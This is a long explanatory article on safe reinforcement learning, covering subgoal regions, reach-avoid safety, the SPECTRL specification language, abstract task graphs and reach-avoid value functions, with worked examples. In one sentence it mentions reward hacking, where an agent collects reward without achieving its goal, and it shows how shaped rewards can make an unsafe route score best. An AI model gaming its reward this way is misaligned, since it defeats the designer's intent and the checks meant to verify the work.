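# Safe reinforcement learning with subgoals and safe sets: what is guaranteed, and under which assumptions

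## Why divide a task into subgoals with safe sets between them?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements about what must not happen. One family of methods breaks a long task into a sequence of regions to reach and specifies which states the agent may pass through on the way to each region.

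The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a distribution over starting states and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The transition rule is the *environment model*. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) includes a test environment with a robot in a building of nine rooms. The robot starts in the bottom-left room. It must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then finish in the top-right one, and it must never touch a block in its way. Its *state* is its position, and an *action* is a speed and a direction. The transition rule in this environment involves no chance. In the four-room grid used in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999),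 a move goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9.

A *policy* is the rule, here usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. One run of the policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in that run. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected value of $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the $r$'s are the rewards and $\gamma \le 1$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Because this expected value is an average over many runs, a policy can score well even if some of its runs are unsafe.

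### What a limit on average cost permits

The most common way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process. The designer assigns a cost to undesirable events and requires the expected discounted sum of costs to be at most a threshold $d$. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this as the standard form. Suppose that hitting the block costs 1 and ends the run, and that $d = 0.1$. Ignoring discounting, a policy that hits the block in one run out of ten has an expected cost of 0.1, so it satisfies the constraint even though the robot crashes about a hundred times in a thousand crossings.

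Lowering the threshold $d$ directly limits the probability of a crash if a crash adds a cost of 1, at most once per run, and costs are not discounted. Expected cost then equals the crash probability, so $d = 0.001$ allows one crash in a thousand runs. But designers often assign a cost to every step spent in a forbidden area, which makes expected cost depend on both how often the robot enters the area and how long it stays. One step there in every tenth run gives the same expected cost as ten steps in every hundredth run.

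Discounting weakens the safety limit more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 230 counts for $0.99^{230} \approx 0.099$, so a policy that crashed at step 230 of every run would still meet a limit of 0.1. The problem gets worse in longer tasks, because later crashes count for less.

The alternative is a condition that each trajectory either meets or fails. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

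$$\Pr(s_t \in \bar{C} \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the safe set, the states that the agent may occupy, and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of leaving it at any point in the run. Setting $\delta = 0.1$ would still allow one bad run in ten, so the form of the condition does not make anyone strict. What it does is fix the thing being counted: runs that went wrong, wherever and for however long they did.

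Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable choice of cost can make the average limit imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted limit of $\delta$ on that expected number guarantees the probabilistic limit, but it can be much stricter than necessary. For example, a policy that leaves the safe set in 5% of runs and stays out for twenty steps each time satisfies the probabilistic limit with $\delta = 0.05$, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, which is twenty times the average limit of 0.05.

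The strictest conditions must hold with probability one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version in which the accumulated cost does not exceed a threshold in any trajectory, except for a set of trajectories with probability zero. If the threshold is zero, this condition is equivalent to the same limit on the average cost, because a quantity that is never negative and averages zero must be zero with probability one. *FISAR* (2020) uses this equivalence to rewrite a per-step constraint as a sum of 0/1 violation costs that may not exceed zero.

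Conditions on whole trajectories also change what the agent has to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) allows at most $\Delta$ units of damage in any single run. In its smallest example, going left earns reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. The best policy goes left exactly $\Delta$ times and then right. No rule based only on the current state can do this, since the state is the same each time. Castellano and colleagues prove that adding the remaining damage budget to the state is sufficient. The nine-room robot has the same difficulty with its subgoals, because in a middle room it needs to know whether it has already visited one of the two required corners.

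### Reaching a region without leaving the safe set

Staying safe is easy for a robot that never moves. The useful requirement joins safety to progress, and control engineers call it *reach-avoid*: reach a target set without first entering an unsafe one. For a starting region $A$, a target region $B$ and a safe set $C$, a trajectory that begins in $A$ succeeds if there is some step $i$ with

$$s_i \in B \quad\text{and}\quad s_0, s_1, \dots, s_i \in C.$$

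The agent fails if it crashes before reaching $B$, or if it stays safe but never gets there. What happens after it reaches $B$ doesn't count, because it belongs to the next leg. $A$ and $B$ are called *subgoal regions*, and getting from one to the next along a safe trajectory is a *subtask*. Jothimurugan and colleagues represent a whole task as an abstract graph, with regions as vertices and subtasks as edges.

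One reason to divide a task into subgoals is sparse reward. If the agent receives 1 for completing the entire task and 0 otherwise, it learns nothing until it completes the task by luck. Suppose there are five subgoals, and random exploration reaches each one from the previous one in one try out of twenty. The agent then reaches all five in a row once in 3.2 million tries ($20^5$). With a separate reward for each subgoal, it first succeeds at each after about twenty tries. Designers can write denser rewards by hand, but Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that this is hard for a long task, and that a poor choice leads to reward hacking, where the agent collects reward without achieving the goal.

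Long tasks also make planning slower. Sutton and colleagues calculated how valuable it was to be in each cell of their four-room grid when the goal was in one of the hallways. When they planned with single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. Every cell had an accurate value after two rounds when they used ready-made policies for walking to a hallway.

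Experiments with neural networks also support dividing tasks. In 2021 Jothimurugan and colleagues tested their method, which trains one policy per subtask, against several competitors on five increasingly long tasks in a simulated sixteen-room building. The competitors failed beyond the second task. Jothimurugan's method handled all five, and the number of training steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. The robot knew its exact position throughout, which helps. Neary, Samyal and colleagues have since trained separate policies for subtasks using only images of the agent's immediate surroundings (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, 2023).

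For safety, the best reason to divide a task may be that the pieces are easier to check. Many algorithms that train a single end-to-end policy produce only the policy and an estimate of its value, a result that Neary and colleagues call opaque for purposes of verification. Their remedy comes from engineering, where teams agree on interfaces between components and test each component against its own requirement. In their example, an agent must cross a labyrinth without touching lava, and the whole system must succeed with probability at least 0.95. Each room has its own policy and its own specification, which requires the agent to reach the exit from *every* permitted entry state within a fixed number of steps with probability at least $p$. The specification covers every entry state because a policy that does well on average might still fail from the states where the previous policy tends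 to deliver the agent.

A component with a checked specification can also be reused. In one test, Neary and colleagues combined already trained policies for a new environment, and their algorithm correctly predicted that the combination would meet the required success probability before the agent took any steps there.

Dividing a task into subgoals has drawbacks. An agent that can only walk from hallway to hallway will never deliberately stop in the middle of a room, so the hallway policies alone cannot solve a task whose goal lies there. Sutton and colleagues also mention work in which adding such multi-step policies slowed planning. Jothimurugan and colleagues concede that their method commits to one sequence of regions, although the best continuation might differ between two states in the same region.

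### Where the idea comes from

Roboticists were chaining controllers with guarantees before reinforcement learning took up the idea. The classic account is *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999). In it, a robot arm had to bat a thrown ping-pong ball across its workspace with a paddle, get it over a beam and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. None of the arm's controllers could do this alone. Each worked like a funnel, driving the ball from any state inside a certain *domain* towards that controller's own goal.

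Two funnels fit together if the goal of the first controller lies inside the domain of the second. The first controller then *prepares* the second. Burridge and colleagues build the chain backwards, starting with the controller whose goal is the goal of the whole task, then adding the controllers that prepare it, and so on. At run time the robot checks the controllers in the same order and uses the first one whose domain contains the ball's current state. The robot doesn't follow a fixed sequence, so if someone knocks the ball sideways, it continues with whichever controller covers the new state.

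Burridge and colleagues restrict each controller's domain to a set of ball states that contains no obstacle and that the ball never leaves while that controller is active. If every domain in the chain has these properties, the combined controller cannot drive the ball into an obstacle.

In the same year, Sutton and colleagues brought a similar structure into reinforcement learning under the name *options*. An option consists of a set of states where it may start, a policy, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A hallway option can start anywhere in its room, follows a short path to one particular hallway, and stops when the agent is outside the room. An option resembles a funnel, but its definition includes no safe set and does not require one option to end where the next may start. The ball-batting robot depended on both. If the first of two options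 ends outside the starting set of the second, the agent skips the second. This does no harm when the aim is to plan faster, but it means that a sequence of options guarantees nothing. Neary and colleagues, who build their room policies as options, add a requirement on where they end. The exit states of each policy must either lie entirely within the entry states of another or not overlap them at all.

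### Three different claims

Someone presenting a robot for the nine rooms might say that it was trained to succeed, that it succeeded in some fraction of tests, or that a proof shows it succeeds with at least some probability under a stated model of the environment. These claims are easy to confuse, and papers often make all three within a few pages.

*Trained to succeed* describes the training objective. Jothimurugan and colleagues, for instance, reward a policy when its trajectory reaches the next region safely. A policy trained this way may still fail to reach the region safely. According to Mestres and colleagues, the common methods for limiting expected cost also generally do not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit while it learns.

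*Succeeded in tests* refers to a measured success rate, which is uncertain and applies only to the conditions tested. Burridge and colleagues ran their chain of controllers 60 times on the real robot, introducing the ball carefully, and it succeeded 49 times, or 82%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Even with no failures, it takes about 300 runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. When the experimenters threw the ball wildly and used an expanded set of controllers, the success rate was 38%.

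A proof of success covers runs that nobody has tried, but only runs of the model. The 82% came from the deployment that Burridge and colleagues describe as theoretically correct, in which the ball should never have left the safe domains. It left them eleven times. The theory assumed that the ball's flight depended on gravity alone and that the vision system's estimate of the ball was accurate, and neither assumption was quite true. Some of the domains also came from simulation and experiment, because the robot's dynamics had no convenient formula. Burridge and colleagues acknowledge that "all theoretical guarantees are subject to operating assumptions". They then added backup controllers whose domains they could not show to be safe, and made the catching step more cautious. This version had less proof behind it but worked better, with 57 successes out of 60, at least on that robot with those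 throws.

Many results combine a proof with a test. Neary and colleagues prove that if every policy meets its subtask specification, some composition of the policies meets the specification for the whole task. They estimate whether each policy meets its specification by running it, so the number they get for the whole task is only as reliable as that sampling. A certificate can replace the sampling. It is a function on states whose checked properties prove a bound on the probability of success or of staying safe, and checking those properties requires a model of the environment.

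As in 1999, a proof about a method does not necessarily cover the machines that run it. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, violations of the safety constraint stay within a stated bound throughout training, and they run policies from their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that the training behind those policies did not satisfy some of the theorem's assumptions, so the robots' performance is test evidence that the theorem does not cover.

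## How is a task written as subgoal regions and safe trajectories?

A proof or a success rate for the nine-room robot means little without a definition of success precise enough to judge any trajectory. The instruction "Visit one of two corner rooms, then the third, and never touch the block" leaves unclear whether the robot may touch the block after it has finished. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) introduced SPECTRL ("specifying tasks for reinforcement learning"), a small formal language for writing such definitions. A SPECTRL formula is true or false of any trajectory, and training aims for the policy that makes it true with the highest probability.

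### The four constructs

A *predicate* is a condition that a single state either meets or fails, and the user can supply any such condition. For example, "reach $x$" holds when the robot is less than one unit from the point $x$ in every coordinate, and "avoid $O$" holds when it is outside the region $O$. Predicates need not be about position. One could be whether a quadcopter's battery still has charge. The agent must be able to tell in any state whether a predicate holds, which real sensors do not always allow.

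SPECTRL builds formulas from predicates with four constructs. For a trajectory with states $s_0, \dots, s_t$:

- "achieve $b$" is true if at least one state meets the predicate $b$;
- "$\phi$ ensuring $b$" is true if the trajectory satisfies the formula $\phi$ and every one of its states meets $b$;
- "$\phi_1; \phi_2$" is true if some cut divides the trajectory into a first part that satisfies $\phi_1$ and a second part that satisfies $\phi_2$;
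- "$\phi_1$ or $\phi_2$" is true if the trajectory satisfies at least one of the two.

Let $S_1$ be the top-left room, $S_2$ the bottom-right room, $S_3$ the top-right room and $O$ the block. With "achieve $S_1$" as shorthand for reaching a state in $S_1$, the nine-room task becomes

$$\big((\text{achieve } S_1 \ \text{ or } \ \text{achieve } S_2);\ \text{achieve } S_3\big)\ \text{ ensuring avoid } O.$$

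An infinite trajectory satisfies a formula if some finite prefix of it does. A robot that hits the block one step after reaching $S_3$ has therefore still succeeded, because the trajectory up to $S_3$ satisfies the formula. The "ensuring" condition applies only until the task is complete, so a robot that must stay safe afterwards needs a further requirement.

### From the formula to the graph

In 2021 Jothimurugan and colleagues showed how to turn any SPECTRL formula into an abstract graph, which has six components:

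$$\mathcal{G} = (U, E, u_0, F, \beta, \mathcal{Z}_{\text{safe}}).$$

The vertices $U$ and edges $E$ form a directed graph with no cycles. Paths start at the initial vertex $u_0$ and should end at one of the final vertices in $F$. The map $\beta$ assigns a subgoal region $\beta(u)$ to each vertex $u$. For each edge $e$, $\mathcal{Z}_{\text{safe}}$ includes a set $\mathcal{Z}^e_{\text{safe}}$ of finite trajectories that the agent may use to get from one end of the edge to the other.

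A trajectory satisfies the graph if there is a path $u_0 \to u_1 \to \dots \to u_k$ to a final vertex, and a choice of steps $0 = i_0 \le i_1 < i_2 < \dots < i_k$, such that

$$s_{i_j} \in \beta(u_j) \ \text{ for every } j \le k, \qquad (s_{i_j}, \dots, s_{i_{j+1}}) \in \mathcal{Z}^{u_j \to u_{j+1}}_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for every } j < k.$$

In words, the agent visits the regions along the path in order, and each stretch between two visits is safe for its edge.

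The construction starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outwards. "Achieve $S_1$" becomes a graph with a single edge, $u_0 \to u_1$. The region of $u_0$ contains all states, the region of $u_1$ is $S_1$, and every trajectory counts as safe. "Achieve $S_2$" and "achieve $S_3$" become two more graphs of the same kind.

"Or" merges the initial vertices of two graphs. Two edges now leave $u_0$, one to $u_1$ and one to $u_2$, and both $u_1$ and $u_2$ are final. The semicolon then attaches the graph for $S_3$. It draws an edge from every final vertex of the first graph to every vertex that directly followed the initial vertex of the second, and it drops that initial vertex. The result has four vertices and four edges, and only $u_3$ is final:

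$$u_0 \to u_1 \to u_3, \qquad u_0 \to u_2 \to u_3.$$

"Ensuring avoid $O$" adds no vertices or edges. For every edge $e$ it replaces the safe trajectories with an intersection:

$$\mathcal{Z}^e_{\text{safe}} \cap \{\text{trajectories whose states all lie outside } O\}.$$

It also removes any states inside $O$ from the subgoal regions. Every trajectory counted as safe before this step, so all four edges now have the same rule, to stay outside $O$, and each edge is a reach-avoid subtask.

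Suppose the robot enters $S_1$ at step 12, leaves, returns at step 20 and reaches $S_3$ at step 31 without touching the block. Its trajectory satisfies the graph along $u_0 \to u_1 \to u_3$ with steps 0, 12 and 31. Steps 0, 20 and 31 also work, but only one valid choice is needed. The trajectory would still satisfy the graph if it included a detour through $S_2$. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) defines single subtasks more strictly, because on the way to one region the agent must stay out of the regions at the ends of the neighbouring edges. The first region the agent enters then determines which edge it has taken.

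The graph depends only on the formula, so it has an edge from $S_2$ to $S_3$ even though walls block the direct route between those two rooms. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar task in which an agent must pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal while avoiding lava. The two keys are equivalent in the graph, but one is much further from the door. The agent has to learn such differences through training.

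### Why the graph and the formula agree

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies a formula exactly when it satisfies the graph built from it (Theorem 3.4). A policy therefore has the same probability of satisfying either one, so replacing the formula with the graph's subtasks does not change the task.

The proof is by induction. The claim holds for "achieve", and each of the other constructs preserves it. A finite trajectory can continue after it reaches the last region, and an "ensuring" wrapped around the formula also applies to that continuation. So the proof also uses a set of *terminal trajectories* for each final vertex, which are the ways the agent may continue without making the formula false.

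For "achieve $b$", the formula and the graph both require a state that meets $b$, and anything may follow it. For "$\phi$ ensuring $b$", the steps $i_1, \dots, i_k$ cut the trajectory into one piece per edge and a remainder. Together these pieces cover every state, so the whole trajectory meets $b$ exactly when every state in each piece does, and intersecting edge by edge is enough. For "or", any path from the merged initial vertex stays in one of the two original graphs.

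A trajectory that satisfies $\phi_1; \phi_2$ has two parts. The first follows a path through the graph for $\phi_1$ and then a terminal trajectory. The second starts with the first edge of a path through the graph for $\phi_2$. The new edge between the two graphs has to cover both the terminal trajectory and that first edge, so each of its safe trajectories is a terminal trajectory followed by a safe trajectory for that first edge.

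This has an odd consequence when the two parts have different safety rules. Suppose a robot must avoid water until it has reached $A$, and then avoid grass on the way to $B$:

$$(\text{achieve } A \text{ ensuring avoid water});\ (\text{achieve } B \text{ ensuring avoid grass}).$$

The formula doesn't specify when the rule changes. The robot may reach $A$ and cross some grass while still avoiding water before it begins the second part. The edge from $A$ to $B$ therefore allows two-stage trajectories that no single safe set describes.

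*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) attaches one set of states to each edge, so every subtask is an ordinary reach-avoid problem. The paper states the same exact equivalence for this simpler graph, but the equivalence appears to fail in the example, because the robot must now avoid grass from the moment it leaves $A$. This new rule is stricter than the formula, since a trajectory that obeys it from $A$ onwards also satisfies the formula. In the nine-room task, one "ensuring" covers the whole task, so the two versions agree.

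Theorem 3.4 also guarantees that the graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has constructs. The construction produces one vertex for each "achieve" plus the initial vertex, so the graph for the nine-room formula, which has three "achieve" constructs, has four vertices. The number of edges can grow faster. A task that offers a choice of ten regions and then a choice of ten more has 21 vertices but 110 edges, because the initial vertex leads to each of the first ten, and each of those leads to each of the second ten. Each edge may need its own policy, so the number of edges is a better guide to the amount of training than the number of vertices.

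### What the language leaves out

A SPECTRL task always ends, because its graph has no cycles. A designer can ask for three rounds between two rooms by writing them out in sequence, but cannot ask for an endless patrol. A formula also cannot express a subtask repeated an unknown number of times, such as "keep stirring until the sauce thickens". Jothimurugan and colleagues list this kind of iteration among the features they would like to add.

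They also list conditionals, where the agent performs a subtask only after observing some property of the environment. "Or" is a partial substitute if the property is part of the state. Suppose a robot should turn left at a junction if a light there is red, and right if it is green. One could write "reach the junction while the light is red, then go left, or reach the junction while the light is green, then go right". But "or" leaves the choice to the agent. A robot that arrives on red but prefers to go right can wait for the light to turn green and still satisfy the formula.

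Whole tasks cannot be joined with "and", so a task that visits rooms in any order has to list the orders. For two rooms, this is just $(A; B)$ or $(B; A)$, but ten rooms have more than 3.6 million orders. The graph's size is linear in the size of the formula, so a formula this long can still produce a very large graph.

SPECTRL also lacks exact timing, since it has no construct for "at the next step". Žikelić and colleagues argue that it can still express any temporal-logic formula whose truth depends only on the first $H$ steps, for some fixed $H$. Their proof lists the acceptable sequences of $H$ labels and writes each as a chain of subgoals joined by semicolons. But each subgoal only requires its label to occur eventually, so the chain for "$a$, then $b$" also accepts $a$, $c$, $b$. The proof works if the state includes a step counter that the predicates can refer to.

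### Temporal logic and reward machines

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the older and broader language that SPECTRL adapts. Its formulas combine conditions on single steps with the operators *next*, *always*, *eventually* and *until*, and each formula is true or false of an infinite trajectory (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*). "Achieve" corresponds to *eventually* and "ensuring" to *always*, except that *always* in LTL means for ever. LTL can therefore express both an endless patrol and a permanent ban on touching the block. To train an agent on an LTL formula, researchers commonly translate it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks which parts of the formula the trajectory has met so far. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) then converts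 the automaton into rewards, so that maximising the long-run average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. LTL's broader range also makes it harder to use. The automaton can contain cycles, so it does not in general break down into a finite sequence of subtasks, and the size of a deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many LTL goals also cannot be learned from samples with the usual guarantees.

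With a reward machine, the designer describes how to reward the agent at each stage of the task. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must deliver coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine moves from its first state to its second when the agent picks up the coffee, and it stops with a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. If the agent breaks a decoration, the machine stops with no reward. Reward machines can contain loops and conditions and can run forever, but they cannot count without limit. For the nine-room task, one state for "has visited a corner" would be enough, whereas the abstract graph needs two vertices because the trip to $S_3$ is a different subtask from each corner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive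 than LTL because they cannot express conditions on infinite sequences, while Subramani and colleagues prove that each can express a task that the other cannot. These claims use different measures of expressiveness. Subramani and colleagues compare the rankings of policies that each method can produce. An LTL formula can rank policies only by their probability of making it true, while a reward machine can also make some successes worth more than others.

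### When the formula is wrong

Theorem 3.4 relates a graph to a formula, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula expresses the intended task, and a small slip in writing the formula can change the task. One of the formulas that Jothimurugan and colleagues tested in the nine rooms is meant to send the robot through either corner to the top-right room "while considering the obstacles". As printed, its "ensuring" covers only the first leg to the top-left room. The robot could reach that room safely, drive back into the block, continue to the top-right room and still satisfy the formula. The block isn't on the way, so the slip probably made no difference to the results. The formula also lacks brackets, and on one reading the robot completes the task as soon as it reaches the top-left room.

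Predicates can go wrong in the same way. In another test, a simulated robot arm must get near a block, hold it, lift it and bring it to a goal. The predicate for holding is true when the gripper is close to the block and the gap between its fingers is about as wide as the block. This is also true when the fingers are placed loosely around the block. That mistake shows up at the next subgoal, because the arm can't lift a block it isn't gripping. But the formula doesn't require the arm to keep hold of the block after lifting it, and "achieve" only requires a predicate to be true in a single state, so the task would count as done if the arm threw the block through the goal.

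An "avoid" requirement applies only to the states that the trajectory records, so a robot can cross a forbidden region between two recorded states without violating it. In the first SPECTRL experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues used a robot that moves up to one unit along each axis per step and an obstacle that covers the square from 4 to 6 on both axes. Ignoring the random disturbance in its motion, the robot can go from (3.9, 5.6) to (4.5, 6.1) in one step. Both points are outside the square, so the move satisfies the formula, but the straight line between them crosses the obstacle's corner. The designer can prevent this by enlarging the forbidden region by the length of the longest possible step, but the agent must then also avoid some harmless positions, and a narrow gap between two obstacles may close.

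## How does an agent learn to reach one subgoal without leaving the safe set?

For a single edge of the abstract graph, the simplest reward is 1 if the run reaches the next region along a safe trajectory and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of completing the subtask, so maximizing expected reward maximizes that probability. Jothimurugan and colleagues define the objective of each edge policy this way, averaging the probability over the states in which the agent actually enters the edge's starting region.

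Most reinforcement-learning algorithms add up rewards for single steps, whereas the reward for reaching the target safely depends on the whole run. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) shows that a small change to the environment turns this reward into a sum of single-step rewards. The robot freezes as soon as it enters either the target or the unsafe region, the remaining time becomes part of the state, and the only reward is 1 for being in the target when time runs out. A robot frozen in the target cannot have entered the unsafe region first, so the expected sum of rewards equals the probability of reaching the target safely within the time limit. No run can earn more than 1, so the sum needs no discounting.

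### Sparse and shaped rewards

An untrained policy rarely earns this reward. In the nine-room experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues gave each run 20 steps, and a run that stopped just short of the door scored the same as one that drove straight into the block. Their training algorithm tries 30 random changes to the network at each update and moves towards the ones that score best. If no run reaches the next room, every change scores 0 and the algorithm cannot rank them.

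In practice they therefore trained with a *shaped* reward, which gives the agent feedback at every step. Each predicate has a number that is positive when the predicate holds and shows by how much. For "reach $x$" the number is 1 minus the distance to $x$. At each step the agent receives the target's number, plus a penalty if the safety predicate's number is negative. An edge with two successive safety rules, such as avoiding water and then avoiding grass, also needs one bit of memory to record whether the agent has entered the water. As long as it has stayed out of the water, the penalty applies only to states that break both rules. Once it has entered the water, it is penalized whenever it is on grass.

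Shaping makes learning faster, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot starts 5 units from its target, moves at most one unit per step and has ten steps. After each step it receives a reward of 1 minus its distance to the target. The direct route takes five steps, and at one of them the robot is 0.2 units inside an obstacle. Its distance rewards are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, then 1 for each of the five steps it waits at the target, so its total is 0, or −0.2 after the safety penalty. The only safe detour takes seven steps, at distances 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and its total is −10 after three steps of waiting. The route through the obstacle therefore has a much higher total under the shaped reward, although it would receive 0 under the 0/1 reward.

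The designer could multiply the penalty by a factor above 50, which makes the detour better in this example. But if the direct route cut only 0.02 units into the obstacle, the factor would have to exceed 500. Large penalties can also make standing still better than trying when every attempt carries some risk. If success has a reward of 1 and a crash has a penalty of $\lambda$, a policy that succeeds in 90% of runs and crashes in 1% is better than standing still only while $\lambda$ is below 90.

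A safer kind of shaping rewards the agent at each step for the decrease in its distance to the target. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the total doesn't depend on the route. Runs that end close to the target still receive more reward than runs that end far away, unless the designer adds a final reward term that cancels the difference.

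Another option is to keep the 0/1 reward and make the task easier at first. Hoshino and Nakahira trained a simulated car to enter and hold a controlled drift without spinning out or leaving the road. Starting from widely scattered states didn't work, because most runs ended before the car got near the target. They instead trained the car first from states close to the drift for a million updates, then widened the range of starting states and continued to five million. The definition of success stays the same throughout, but the simulator must be able to start a run in any chosen state.

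### A Bellman equation for reaching and avoiding

A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. With ordinary rewards, the value is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This sum works poorly for reach-avoid tasks because rewards from good steps can offset the penalty for a collision. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) replaces the sum with minima and maxima.

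Their method needs two margin functions. The target margin $\ell(s)$ is zero or negative inside the target and positive outside it. The safety margin $h(s)$ is positive in the unsafe region and zero or negative elsewhere. Distances, with suitable signs, are a natural choice for both. If $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $a$, the equation without discounting is

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

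The inner minimum is the best target margin the agent can get, now or later. The outer maximum makes the value at least as large as the worst safety margin along the way, so getting close to the target cannot offset a collision. The value is zero or less exactly when some sequence of actions reaches the target safely.

For example, a robot is in a corridor of five cells, with a block in cell 2 and the target in cell 5. The robot can move one cell left or right, or stay where it is.

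| Cell | $\ell$ | $h$ | $V$, no discount | $V$, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (behind the block) | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1.48 |
| 2 (the block) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.52 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 5 (the target) | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Without discounting, the equation also has wrong solutions. For example, the value of cell 1 can be −1 instead of 1. The robot can stay in cell 1, so the equation there becomes $\max\{-1, \min\{4, -1\}\} = -1$, which holds. The negative value indicates success even though the robot is trapped behind the block. The equation allows this because each step can defer arrival to the next one forever.

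The discounted update removes these false solutions:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{\ell(s), h(s)\} + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value the state would have if the run ended there. One can think of each step as ending the run with probability $1-\gamma$, so waiting forever no longer counts as arriving. For cell 4, the update gives $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$. Cell 3 then gets $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-0.8) = -0.52$, and cell 1 can only have the value 1.48.

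Discounting raises the values, so the method may reject a state from which success is possible, but it never accepts one from which success is impossible. In a longer corridor with the block further away, a cell three steps from the target would get −0.17 and a cell four steps away +0.25, even though the robot can easily walk to the target from the latter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value four steps away is −0.86, which has the right sign. Hsu and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes arbitrarily tight as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

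### When the same action can end differently

The sign of $V$ answers a yes-or-no question, and in a random environment the answer is often unhelpful. One way to keep the question is to treat the disturbance as an opponent who always picks the worst case. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, show what this can cost with a system whose state is a single number:

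$$x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w), \qquad |u| \le 1, \quad |w| \le 4.$$

The controller chooses $u$ and must bring $x$ to between −2 and −1 without reaching −2. An opponent who always sets $w = 4$ can keep $x$ out of the target from any starting point outside it, so in the worst case only states already in the target succeed. But the disturbance is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a long run of fours practically never happens, so the learned probability of success is high over a much larger range of states.

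Averaging the margins over possible next states doesn't give a probability. A state that leads to values of −3 and +1 with equal chance has an average of −1, which looks like success although half the runs fail. Fontanari and colleagues drop the margins and learn the probability itself, for a policy that someone has already trained. After each observed move from $x$ to $x'$, their algorithm shifts its estimate $V(x)$ towards

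$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x \text{ is unsafe},\\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in the target},\\ V(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the estimate is 0.5 at $x$ and 0.9 at $x'$, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate at $x$ to 0.54. This method, called *temporal-difference learning*, adjusts each estimate toward the next one, and the randomness averages out over many moves. The algorithm needs samples of the dynamics but no formula for them.

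Fontanari and colleagues don't use discounting, so they must assume that every run eventually enters either the target or the unsafe region. Otherwise, the robot could be trapped in a region it never leaves, where any constant value satisfies the rule. They also tried training with failures only, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Without a target, no state supplied a value of 1 to learn from, and the network classified every test state as unsafe, including the 23.6% from which the robot had at least a 99% chance of staying upright.

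To check their estimates, they ran 4,000 simulations from each of 1,000 states and tested whether the network could tell which states had at least a 99% chance of success. On the hopping robot, a worst-case method missed more of the failing states than the probabilistic network did, by about four percentage points in the median run, and raised more false alarms. The worst-case method counts a state as failing if an opponent could make it fail, so some of its false alarms are states that do have a 99% chance of success. Missed failures are errors under either definition. The probabilistic method took about eight and a half hours, compared with six minutes for the worst-case method.

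Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, bring the margins back and still obtain a statement about probability. They want the cheapest policy, for example the one that uses the least battery, among those that reach the target safely with probability at least $p$. From states where no policy can manage $p$, the aim is simply the highest probability. For a given policy, their equation is

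$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}\Big\}.$$

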